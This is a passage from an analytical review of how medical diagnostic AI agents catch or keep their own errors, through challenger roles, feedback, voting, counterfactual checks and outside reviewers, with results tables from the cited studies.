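The roles debate before each step. The same model writes the diagnosis and the Challenger's objection, so the Challenger is a form of self-critique and presumably has the same gaps in knowledge. But unlike a critic that only rereads the case, it can propose a test. A doubt about the diagnosis can then lead to new evidence, which may settle the matter better than more argument would.

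A case from the journal version of the study, recounted in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), shows what this might achieve. A patient had suffered months of falls and leg weakness, with easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and suggested scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed. Nerve disease explained the weak legs but not the bleeding gums, and the Challenger should point out this kind of mismatch. But the example doesn't show which role made the connection.

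The 2025 preprint compares several versions of the system on the 304 journal cases, all using OpenAI's o3:

| Setup | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone, with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| One panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several panels, then a final panel that picks the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel made o3 much cheaper but raised its accuracy by only 3.3 points, or ten patients, which was not statistically significant. This is a net figure, so the panel might, for example, have corrected 40 of o3's misdiagnoses and misdiagnosed 30 patients whom o3 alone got right. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points. o3's accuracy improved significantly only when several panels were run separately and an answer was chosen from among theirs, which is closer to making several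 fresh attempts than to a model correcting itself.

### No test without the Challenger

Nori and colleagues credit the Challenger and the explicit list of hypotheses for the panel's tendency to reconsider its diagnosis. They base this on reading cases in which the panel disagreed with o3 working alone. The panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis, while o3 seemed to anchor on first impressions.

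This is suggestive, but the method has two weaknesses. It leaves out cases in which both systems made the same mistake, so it can't show how often the Challenger failed to overturn a wrong diagnosis. The panel's prompt also differs from the short baseline prompt in many ways besides the Challenger. It tells the model to rank the possible diagnoses, compare tests and consider cost, and any of these instructions could explain the difference in results.

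None of the preprint's five variants tests the panel with only four of its five roles. The variants instead restrict the panel to the opening summary or to questions, give it a budget, remove the budget, or run several panels at once. The results therefore can't show how much any one role contributes to the gains. A test without the Challenger should also count the correct diagnoses that the panel abandons, because the Challenger's job is to object, and it may object to correct diagnoses too.

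Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark couldn't measure false alarms, because none of its 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. In a family practice, a system that keeps looking for reasons to doubt a diagnosis of tension-type headache might send many patients for scans they don't need.

### The physicians' conditions

In the preprint, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain attempted the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% right. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases and their answers are online. In real life, most would have looked things up or referred such patients to a specialist. Their score shows how hard the cases are for an unaided generalist, but it isn't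 a fair estimate of what a hospital would achieve.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 relaxed these conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% on the complex cases, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. A cheaper configuration scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. The study still didn't include specialist teams.

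The journal version also added more typical cases from an emergency department, which partly address the earlier weakness. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and the physicians 47%. Much of that lead may come from the underlying model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that results depend heavily on which model plays the panel and that the panel itself adds limited gains in emergencies. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) likewise notes that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement comes from stronger base models. If so, the scores are better evidence that recent models diagnose well than that a built-in challenger corrects their diagnoses.

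### The same final score from very different agents

A high final score could come from an agent that was right from the start, or from one that was often wrong and recovered. Final accuracy alone doesn't reveal the initial accuracy, the correction rate or the corruption rate. These invented agents would all match MIRA's 88.9% on 574 patients:

| Agent | Right at first | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses corrupted | Right at the end |
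|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 510 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 510 | 510 |
| Starts badly and recovers | 344 | 172 of 230 | 6 of 344 | 510 |
| Starts well and talks itself out of it | 545 | 0 of 29 | 35 of 545 | 510 |

A developer would want to treat these agents differently. The second depends on its later steps, so cutting them to save money would badly hurt its performance. The third would do better if it stopped after its first diagnosis. Ferber and colleagues filtered out patients whose first symptoms point to the wrong disease. With patients like these, the second agent might correct its wrong first diagnoses, but the first and third would probably leave most of theirs in place.

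Researchers could find out which kind of agent they have with little extra work. After each test result, they could copy the transcript into a separate session, ask the same model for its leading diagnosis, and check whether it is correct. They should keep this answer out of the agent's own prompt, because seeing an earlier choice can influence later ones. They would also need to record whether each change in diagnosis followed new evidence or only a review of the old evidence. Logs from systems such as MIRA and MAI-DxO may already contain enough data to do this.

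### Patients who return after a failed treatment

A failed treatment gives an agent strong outside evidence that the diagnosis may have been wrong. *Learning from Expert-Corrected Misdiagnoses* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in traditional Chinese medicine, using 820 consultations from three published books of case records. In each case, a treatment had failed and an expert then identified the mistake. Practitioners in this tradition diagnose a syndrome, a pattern of findings that directly determines the treatment, so a wrong syndrome leads to the wrong remedy.

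An agent built on DeepSeek-Flash could take up to ten actions, such as asking about a group of symptoms or examining the tongue or pulse. It then had to name the current syndrome, explain the first practitioner's error and propose a new treatment. The researchers also let the agent improve its own written instructions by studying failed consultations. These are the average results on 141 cases that it had not seen during this process:

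| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized an earlier error | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Named the expert's syndrome | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| Chose the expert's main treatment principle | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Kept part of the failed treatment approach | 44.1% | 38.2% |

The last row covers the 130 cases in which the expert had abandoned part of the earlier approach. The agent nearly always recognized that the previous practitioner had gone wrong, yet in about two out of five cases its new plan still included something the expert had dropped. In experiments on mathematics problems, models similarly noticed errors more often than they fixed them. The consequence is more serious in medicine because the patient may receive more of a treatment that has already failed.

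The recognition rate is less impressive than it looks. The agent's first prompt listed the earlier diagnoses and treatments and how the patient had responded, which showed that they had failed. Every case contained a mistake, and the agent got credit for naming any one of the errors on the expert's list, which had 2.7 entries on average. An agent that habitually faulted the previous practitioner would score well. The study had no cases in which the first diagnosis was right and the treatment failed for some other reason, so it can't show how often the agent would reject a correct diagnosis. The agent was also judging another practitioner's errors, and models may be quicker to reject those than their own.

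The reference standard also limits the results, because the right answer is one expert's published analysis, with no biopsy or scan to confirm it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which three licensed practitioners examined the same 40 patients and agreed on the diagnosis in only 31.7% of cases, so another expert might have marked many of the agent's answers differently. DeepSeek-Flash, the model behind the agent, also judged whether the agent's syndromes and stated errors matched the expert's, and it may have judged its own wording too leniently. The treatment figures come from comparing items on a fixed list of 24 treatment elements, with no model as judge. But any element that the expert dropped counts as a mistake, even if a second expert would have kept it. The 38.2% therefore measures disagreement with the books and doesn't show how many patients would have been harmed.

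Still, the comparison uses the same reference for every version of the agent. One version was told which of its answers were wrong but did not see the experts' reasoning. It added one instruction to its prompt, which was to state the previous practitioner's wrong approach and check whether the new plan still contained it. This version kept part of the failed approach in 38.5% of cases, almost the same as the version that read the experts' analyses. Explicitly comparing a new plan with the failed one therefore seems to help a little, although the researchers tested only one model.

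### What trials and reports from use record

Field studies of diagnostic AI mostly record final outcomes. In primary care, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health have built an assistant for live use, which Ferber and colleagues describe as a safety net that makes suggestions to physicians. It does not act on its own. If a diagnosis improves after a suggestion, the improvement may be due as much to the doctor's judgment as to the model's, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would have corrected its own mistake.

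*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A language model reads the clinical notes to help distinguish sepsis from conditions that resemble it. The researchers tested the system on live hospital data, where notes may be incomplete. This is a harder and more realistic test than using finished case records. But the system predicts only one condition, and its accuracy does not show whether an agent would revise a diagnosis it had already made.

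Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital where the MIMIC-IV records come from. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had given no start date.

| Study or system | Setting | What it records | Correction between the agent's attempts |
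|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Past emergency records | Final diagnosis, treatment and order of actions | Not measured |
| MAI-DxO | Published cases and emergency records | Final diagnosis and cost, with selected transcripts | Not measured |
| Failed-treatment study | Published case records | Recognition of another practitioner's error, and the new plan | Not measured |
| COMPOSER-LLM | Live hospital data | Sepsis predictions | Does not apply |
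| Planned Boston study | Live patients | The agent's assessments beside the physicians' | Not among the announced comparisons |

None of these studies measures how often an agent corrects a wrong diagnosis, or replaces a right one with a wrong one, between attempts. The Boston study could measure this if the researchers saved the agent's working diagnosis after every answer and test result. They would also need to wait for a reliable final diagnosis, because an agent and a physician who agree on the day could both have missed the same disease.

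Incident reports could not fill this gap by themselves. They usually begin with a patient who was harmed or nearly harmed, so they can show that an agent kept a wrong diagnosis and sometimes why. They leave out patients whose diagnosis the agent corrected in time, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents correct their wrong diagnoses. Reports would be much more informative if they included the agent's earlier answers and the evidence it had available for each. A final note of "migraine" doesn't show whether the agent never considered GCA or considered it and then rejected it.

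### When a fix can be tested at once

An agent that repairs software has a great advantage over one that treats patients, because it can run the program after each change and see whether the fault is gone. In the *Reflexion* study, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write short Python programs, run them against tests it had also written, reflect on any failure and try again. The agent solved 91% of the problems in a set called HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

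On a second set, MBPP, the same method lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues trace the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the agent's own tests, about 1% were wrong on HumanEval and 16% on MBPP. When a faulty program passed, the agent submitted it. Instant feedback helped only when the test was good, even though these were small programs that the agent had just written, and their faults are easier to reproduce than those in a large running system.

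Medical treatment is a much worse test of a diagnosis. A patient can improve under a wrong diagnosis, because a headache may fade by itself and steroids relieve many kinds of inflammation. It may also take days or weeks to see that a treatment has failed. After a failed fix, a programmer can restore the previous version and try something else, but a patient who has lost their sight to untreated giant cell arteritis will rarely get it back.

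## Trials of checks inside the loop

The checks that developers have tried inside the loop bring in new facts about the patient, test the existing facts in a new way, or give the model another try. New facts should help most, since they can expose mistakes that rereading would never reveal. Changes to the prompt, such as telling the model to verify before revising or withholding the question until the model has the evidence, mainly limit the harm that a loop does.

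### Comparing each finding with the image

*EndoCogniAgent* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that interprets still images from endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the gut with a camera. GPT-4.1 plans each step and picks a specialized image tool, such as one that outlines a growth or names its type. The tool returns its finding as text. GPT-4o then compares this text with the original image and with earlier findings, scores both comparisons, and writes advice if something doesn't fit. The software marks the finding as validated or pending. If it is pending, GPT-4.1 looks for more evidence, for example by running a different tool on the same area.

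Under this check, a finding that contradicts an earlier one stays pending until the agent has investigated further, and the agent can then revise its diagnosis. Simply requiring new findings to agree with old ones would prevent the agent from correcting its first mistake. In one example, a tool described the lining of the gut as normal, but GPT-4o noticed a bulge in the image. After three rounds, the agent had located a polyp that a single pass had missed.

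The researchers added the system's parts one at a time and tested each version on a benchmark of 6,132 questions. The first three columns show the share of correct answers, and the last two show the share of texts that a grading model found clinically acceptable.

| Setup | Type of lesion | Number of lesions | Location | Captions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 66.2% | 83.9% | 38.3% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
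| Tools, no check | 61.5% | 86.6% | 82.1% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Tools and check | 69.1% | 88.6% | 76.7% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Tools, check and memory | 75.3% | 92.9% | 88.2% | 64.0% | 78.2% |

The check helped most with reports, which combine many findings and so are most affected by unsupported ones. But it made the agent worse at locating lesions until the researchers added a memory of earlier findings. GPT-4o located only 38% of lesions by itself, so it was probably overriding a more accurate tool. GPT-4o alone also wrote better captions than the full system.

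Going back to the image seems to matter. An agent that only reflected on its reasoning in words averaged 54.3% on the first three tasks, below the 62.8% GPT-4o reached by answering once. In a sample of 100 questions, three endoscopists who didn't know which system had written each text accepted 71% of the full system's texts and 50% of GPT-4o's. They didn't rate a version without the check, so this result supports the system as a whole rather than the check itself. Tang and colleagues also don't report how often the check held up a correct finding.

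### Predicting a test result before seeing it

An agent can also explain away a result that contradicts its diagnosis, as GPT-5 did in about a fifth of its failures on *MedEinst*. DxChain, which Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thinking Like a Clinician*, makes this harder. Before seeing a result, the agent has to write down what it expects, such as a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A language model then scores how strongly the result conflicts with that expectation, and if the score is high, the agent has to plan again.

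On 1,000 real records of heart patients, GPT-4.1 mini named the main diagnosis correctly in 74.1% of cases. A structured summary of the patient raised this to 75.4%, and the planning stage, which includes the predictions, raised it to 86.7%. In a final debate, one copy of the model defended the diagnosis and another attacked it. Accuracy on the main diagnosis stayed about the same, at 86.3%, but the match with the patients' full lists of diagnoses improved.

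The predictions may not have caused the 11-point gain from planning. The same stage also added searches, specialist agents and material retrieved from other sources, and the system could draw on a library of 500 further heart records. On 2,400 abdominal cases, which had no such library, the full system beat the plain model by only 1.8 points, although the plain model already scored 88.9%, which left less room to improve. A test that removed only the predictions would show whether they caused the gain.

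Even if predictions help, they test only the diseases the agent already has in mind. An agent that suspects migraine would expect a normal brain scan, and a patient with giant cell arteritis (GCA) would probably have one. The normal scan would then make the agent more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Being told that the diagnosis is wrong

Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Adaptive Reasoning and Acting in Medical Language Agents*, gave their agent a much stronger signal. They used AgentClinic, a simulated clinic in which language models play the doctor, the patient, the source of test results and a moderator that is given the correct diagnosis. When the moderator marks a diagnosis wrong, the doctor writes a lesson and the consultation starts again with only that lesson carried over, so the second attempt is close to a fresh one.

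The experiment covers 15 cases, but the paper describes only one retry in detail. The patient in that case had myasthenia gravis, in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. GPT-3.5 first diagnosed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different nerve disorder. The lesson for the next attempt was to test patients with double vision, weak arms and trouble climbing stairs for acetylcholine receptor antibodies instead of ordering an MRI scan. The second attempt reached the right diagnosis after 12 questions and that one test. The lesson had already named the test that identifies the disease, which makes this result much less impressive.

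In real care, this signal seldom arrives in time, and the consultation can't be restarted with the patient in the same condition. The trial also stops once the agent reaches the right diagnosis, so it doesn't test whether the agent would abandon a correct diagnosis.

Outside medicine, there is better evidence that feedback adds something a model can't supply itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions of the same flawed answers with and without feedback from a user pointing out the problem. On realistic examples, a large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

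*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this remaining failure under nearly ideal conditions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then leveled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they would have reached by fully using the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was three to eight points.

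Poor feedback explains only part of this. The researchers had o4-mini classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. Some of the question sets are small, so the 100% figures may rest on very few errors. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

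Detailed feedback worked much better than a bare verdict. Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when told only "The answer is wrong!" On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. Jiang and colleagues improved results somewhat by having the model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried. A diagnostic agent could use the same filter, but only once a test had excluded a disease, because otherwise it would have no grounds for discarding its first diagnosis.

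### Working back from the diagnosis

When no new facts are available, an agent can still test the old ones in a different way. *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Dual-Inf, that does this by reasoning from findings to diagnoses and back. A model first reads the patient's notes and lists possible diagnoses with the findings that support them. A second copy is given only the diagnoses and lists the symptoms and test results that each disease usually produces. A third compares these with the notes, deletes unsupported explanations and adds any that the first copy missed. If a diagnosis has fewer than three supporting findings, the first copy reconsiders it. The process can repeat up to five times.

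The second copy works without the patient's notes, so it can't adjust the expected symptoms to fit the patient. This makes the comparison more independent than an ordinary self-critique.

The researchers tested Dual-Inf on 560 notes from medical exercises, for which physicians had written lists of plausible diagnoses. These are the results with GPT-4:

| Method | Accuracy of the diagnoses |
|---|---|
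| One chain of reasoning | 0.440 |
| One chain with a prompt designed for diagnosis | 0.453 |
| Five chains, keeping the most consistent diagnoses | 0.472 |
| Dual-Inf | 0.533 |

The six-point gain over voting is statistically significant and also appeared with other models. But Dual-Inf can use three prompts in each of five rounds, while voting uses five chains of reasoning, so the extra computation may account for part of the gain. The results also don't show how many correct diagnoses the model dropped when it had to reconsider them.

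The main weakness is that the expected symptoms come from the model's own memory. If the model has learned the wrong symptoms for a disease, it will check the patient against those, a risk Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Counting supporting findings creates another problem. In the failed headache dialogue, the notes contained several details that fit tension-type headache and only one, the headache itself, that fit GCA. Dual-Inf would therefore have flagged GCA as the doubtful diagnosis.

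The backward step could still have been useful there because, for GCA, it would presumably have listed the symptoms the agent never asked about. Dual-Inf works from finished notes and can't ask questions, but an agent could ask about every expected symptom missing from its record.

### Changing a finding to test the diagnosis

Doctors in training often have to say how their diagnosis would change if an important symptom were absent. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this exercise into a check. A model first proposes three diagnoses, and copies of it act as specialists. Each specialist edits the case, for example by changing "fever present" to "no fever", and diagnoses the edited version. If a diagnosis stays the same without its main evidence, that evidence may not have been the real reason for it.

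The specialists receive a score for each edit, which the researchers call the counterfactual probability gap:

$$\text{CPG} = |P(d \mid C) - P(\hat{d} \mid C')|$$

Here *C* is the original case and *d* its diagnosis, while *C*′ is the edited case and *d̂* the model's diagnosis of it. The probabilities come from the model's output. If the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.90 to 0.50 when the fever is removed, the gap is 0.40.

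This score can mislead because *d* and *d̂* can be different diseases. If removing the fever changes the diagnosis from pneumonia at 0.90 to a blood clot at 0.90, the gap is zero even though the fever decided the diagnosis. The software also considers how far the diagnosis changed when it chooses which edits to show, but the specialists may still misread a low score. In the paper's main example, removing a group of findings that included a normal heart scan changed the diagnosis to a heart-related cause, but a specialist treated these findings as uninformative because the gap was small.

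The method had the highest average accuracy for all seven models tested. It beat a standard reasoning prompt by an average of 13.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2.2 points for the medical model m1. GPT-5 mini reached 93.6% on four common abdominal diseases and 66.0% on published case reports. The test sets contained only 80 to 100 cases each.

It is less clear that the edits caused the gains. Without the edits, Llama's accuracy in a test on 30 cases fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, a difference of six cases that could be due to chance.

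The edits also deserve less credit than they get in the main example. A man with bleeding in the brain had fluid in his lungs. Some of the specialists first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung injury, but the correct diagnosis was neurogenic pulmonary edema, in which a brain injury causes the fluid. The edits showed that frothy secretions and crackling breath sounds mattered, but these findings fit both diagnoses. The order of events distinguished the two diagnoses, since the brain injury had come first. Two agents stressed this order, and one of them was an "independent clinician" that doesn't edit cases.

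A more basic limit is that the final diagnosis has to come from the original list of three. If GCA isn't on that list, no later round can add it. Inserting a finding might help with this. An agent could add "jaw pain when chewing" to a headache case, and if the diagnosis changed to GCA, it would have a good reason to ask the patient about that symptom. You et al. use insertions sparingly and only to test existing diagnoses, so we can't tell from their trial whether this would work.

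### Interrupting the model at a failed equation

All of these checks begin after the model has written a diagnosis or a finding. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (*Catch It Where It Happens*, November 2026) intervene while the model is still reasoning. As the model works through a mathematics problem, ordinary software picks out each completed equation, puts numbers into both sides and compares the results. If they differ, the software stops the model, deletes anything written after the faulty line, and adds the two values with a short message such as "Wait, the line above is not correct". The model then continues from there.

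The check takes about 25 milliseconds and made answers only 6–7% longer. Across 2,700 problems with five attempts at each, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points for Qwen3-30B, 3.0 for Gemma-4-12B and 1.4 for Qwen3-4B. Answers without a failed equation were about as accurate as before, which is good evidence that the interruptions caused the gains.

The check missed many errors, however. Depending on the model, it found a faulty equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, and interrupting the model led to a correct answer in 21–51% of those cases. An answer can contain only true equations and still be wrong if the model misread the problem or started from a false assumption. The software can also flag an equation that is true under the problem's conditions.

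Arithmetic suits this method because an equation can be checked on its own. A reader can see that 5 × 16 is not 96 without knowing what problem it came from. A statement such as "this headache fits tension-type headache" cannot be checked this way, and it may be true while the diagnosis is wrong, as it was for the patient with GCA.

Some statements in a diagnosis are easier to check. Software could compare a quoted laboratory value with the latest one in the record, which would catch an outdated clotting time like the one in *MedCache*. It could also stop an agent from writing "no jaw pain" when the transcript contains no question about the jaw. These checks would remove false statements about the patient, but somebody would still have to interpret the true ones.

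### Training a model to correct itself

The remaining methods add no facts and no new test. In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to notice and correct their own mistakes within a single answer. To make the training examples, they had a larger model produce wrong steps in medical answers, write a question about each mistake, answer it and correct the step. They kept an example only if the correction matched the known right answer in at least 80% of repeated trials.

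They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 examples, leaving out parts of them in some versions:

| What the training examples contain | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| The mistake and the correction | 57.3% | 63.3% |
| The same, with the question | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| The same, with the answer to the question | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| The same, with both question and answer | 75.5% | 75.3% |

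The comparison is well designed because every version used the same 2,000 cases. Training on mistakes and their corrections hardly helped on MedQA, while training on the full examples raised accuracy by 18.5 points. The effect depended on the model, as Llama 3.1 8B gained only 6.2 points from the same kind of training.

The scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether the trained model corrected more wrong answers or made fewer mistakes at the start. The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary examples with no mistake, but generally got the best results without them, so the best version learned only from examples in which something had to change. A model trained this way might look for a mistake in a sound diagnosis and abandon a right answer. Only a count of the right answers it abandons would show whether this happens.

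It is also unclear how much this training would help the strongest models. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3% on MedQA without it, so it makes far fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to correct. Because these are exam questions, a model that has learned to question its own reasoning may still not have learned to ask a patient for more information.

### Fresh attempts and voting

If a developer runs several fresh attempts and keeps the most common answer, occasional slips cancel out. Suppose that the model diagnoses a particular patient correctly with probability *q* each time, and that its wrong attempts all name the same other disease. The chance that a majority of five attempts is right is then

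$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}$$

For a patient with *q* = 0.7, voting raises the chance of a right diagnosis from 70% to 84%. For one with *q* = 0.4, it lowers the chance from 40% to 32%. Voting therefore improves accuracy for patients the model usually diagnoses correctly and reduces it for those it usually misdiagnoses. If the wrong attempts name several different diseases, the right one can win with fewer votes.

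In the medical test by Zhou and colleagues, combining five chains of reasoning raised GPT-4's score by only about three points over a single chain and took five times the work.

Average accuracy can also hide how unreliable a model is on individual cases. Elimelech and colleagues counted the problems that each model solved in all five attempts:

| Model | Average accuracy | Right all five times | Average with interruptions | Right all five times with interruptions |
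|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 29.5% | 68.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 15.9% | 48.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 9.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% |

Qwen3-30B was right on most attempts, but it solved fewer than a third of the problems five times out of five. If every problem had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, that share would have been only about 9%. So it reliably solved some problems and reliably failed others, and another try mainly helps with those in between. The interruptions also helped mainly with those problems. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it had solved in one to three of four other attempts.

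These are small models working on mathematics, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current diagnostic agent would perform. But the same two measures would be useful in medicine, because a patient has one consultation and a diagnosis that is right three times out of five is hard to rely on.

### Agreement and confidence as warning signs

A loop also needs a rule for when to stop, and developers often use agreement or confidence. By the earlier calculation, agreement is good evidence only if the model would be unlikely to repeat a wrong diagnosis. You and colleagues provide a rough test of this in medicine, using discussions among copies of Llama 3.1 8B acting as specialists. The system accepted a diagnosis immediately if at least 75% of the specialists agreed on it.

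The specialists reached this level of agreement in 75.8%, 77.0% and 64.2% of cases in the three test sets, or 72.3% on average. Average accuracy was 39.0%. Even if the specialists had agreed in every case that was diagnosed correctly, they would have agreed on a wrong diagnosis in 33.3% of cases, so at least 46% of the diagnoses they agreed on were wrong.

Part of this is due to one test set, whose reference answers are often vague, such as "fever, unspecified", so a sensible specific diagnosis could count as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small and fairly old model. Still, the specialists were all copies of the same model, and they read one another's opinions before agreeing. Before developers stop a loop as soon as such copies agree, they should measure how often the agreed diagnosis is right.

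Confidence was no better a guide to the right diagnosis in the case of the man with fluid in his lungs. In the first round, two specialists wrongly chose ARDS, with probabilities of 0.935 and 0.615. Another chose neurogenic pulmonary edema with a probability of only 0.147. The independent clinician gave the same diagnosis in other words, "pulmonary edema due to central nervous system insult", with a probability of 0.025. The unusual wording may partly explain the low figure, because a model divides its probability for a diagnosis among the many ways of phrasing it.

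This case shows why a fixed confidence threshold would be risky. If the loop had stopped at the first diagnosis with a probability above 0.9, it would have settled on ARDS, which was wrong. More discussion didn't make the probabilities more useful. In the last round, one specialist supported ARDS at 0.986 and another supported the correct diagnosis at 0.996. A single case can't show how often high confidence goes with a wrong diagnosis.

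## Trials of outside reviewers: other models and clinicians

The copies of Llama 3.1 8B that played medical specialists often agreed on a wrong diagnosis. A different model or a doctor might have had knowledge that those copies lacked. How much an outside reviewer helps depends on its accuracy and on which cases it gets wrong, because a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent will approve them.

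### What a second opinion can catch

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases, in which a model is wrong in 75 and a clinician in 95. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.075 × 0.095 ≈ 0.7%), but in the audit both are wrong in 15. The last column below adds a pair that shares most of its errors.

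| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Only the model wrong | 68 | 60 | 15 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 88 | 80 | 35 |
| Both right | 837 | 845 | 890 |

The model and the clinician are equally accurate in all three columns, but the clinician could catch 68 of the model's 75 errors in the first column and only 15 in the last. If two wrong diagnoses always name the same disease, the pair in the last column agrees most often, in 95% of cases, even though that clinician is the worst check on the model.

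Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure this overlap on its own patients before it adopts a model. They suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, which seems too strict. The middle pair would fail, with 2.1 times the expected number, even though the clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong. By their calculation, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, because a sample of that size contains so few shared errors. It would be easier to measure and act on the share of the agent's misdiagnosed cases that the reviewer gets right.

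Someone also has to settle the disagreements. The middle column has 140, and the clinician is right in 60 and the model in 80. Always siding with the same party would be no better than using that party alone. Amoei and colleagues would send these cases to a second clinician who has seen neither opinion. A perfect judge would reduce the errors to 15, but the hospital would need another doctor's time for 14% of its patients.

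### How often models make the same mistake

Different models share far more errors than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

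Recent models show the same pattern outside medicine. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test on financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on 483 passages. At least one of them was wrong on 43 passages and both were wrong on 27, so each must have made 35 errors. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only two or three passages. Had either model reviewed the other's answers, it would have had the right answer for only eight of the 35 errors.

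In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1 missed five of 233 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 missed eight and Gemini 3 Pro missed nine. The paper concludes that the models' error patterns diverge significantly. However, its published significance tests fit these totals only if Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that neither model would have been much use as a reviewer of GPT-5.1.

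*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven current systems on 32 real patient cases, most with X-rays or scans. All seven failed the same 11 cases. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The researchers picked cases with a feature likely to mislead a model, and they may sell evaluations on the benchmark, so these figures are weak evidence of how the systems would do on ordinary patients. Across all the cases, a pair of systems both passed or both failed 74% of the time, only modestly above the 67% expected if their failures were independent.

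Systems that fail on the same case can give different wrong answers. In one case, a 73-year-old woman had a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven systems failed, but some placed a fracture in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. A doctor who saw two conflicting answers would have known that at least one was wrong.

Physicians' errors overlap less with those of models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases. The cases a model missed were harder for physicians too, but they still listed the right diagnosis in 30–38% of them, depending on the model. Combining physicians' and models' lists gave more accurate diagnoses than combining only physicians' or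 only models' lists. The answers were given separately and combined statistically, so neither side could lead the other to abandon a correct one.

### Trials of reviewer models

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, built a reviewer for clinical notes. Two agents read a note separately and decide whether it contains an error. If they disagree, a third agent reads their reasoning and confidence scores and makes the decision. The same procedure then finds the faulty sentence, and a single agent rewrites it. These are the results on MEDEC, a public set of clinical notes:

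| Model | Error detection, alone | Error detection, with MedGuards | Right sentence found, alone | Right sentence found, with MedGuards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 69.6% | 77.0% | 31.8% | 71.6% |
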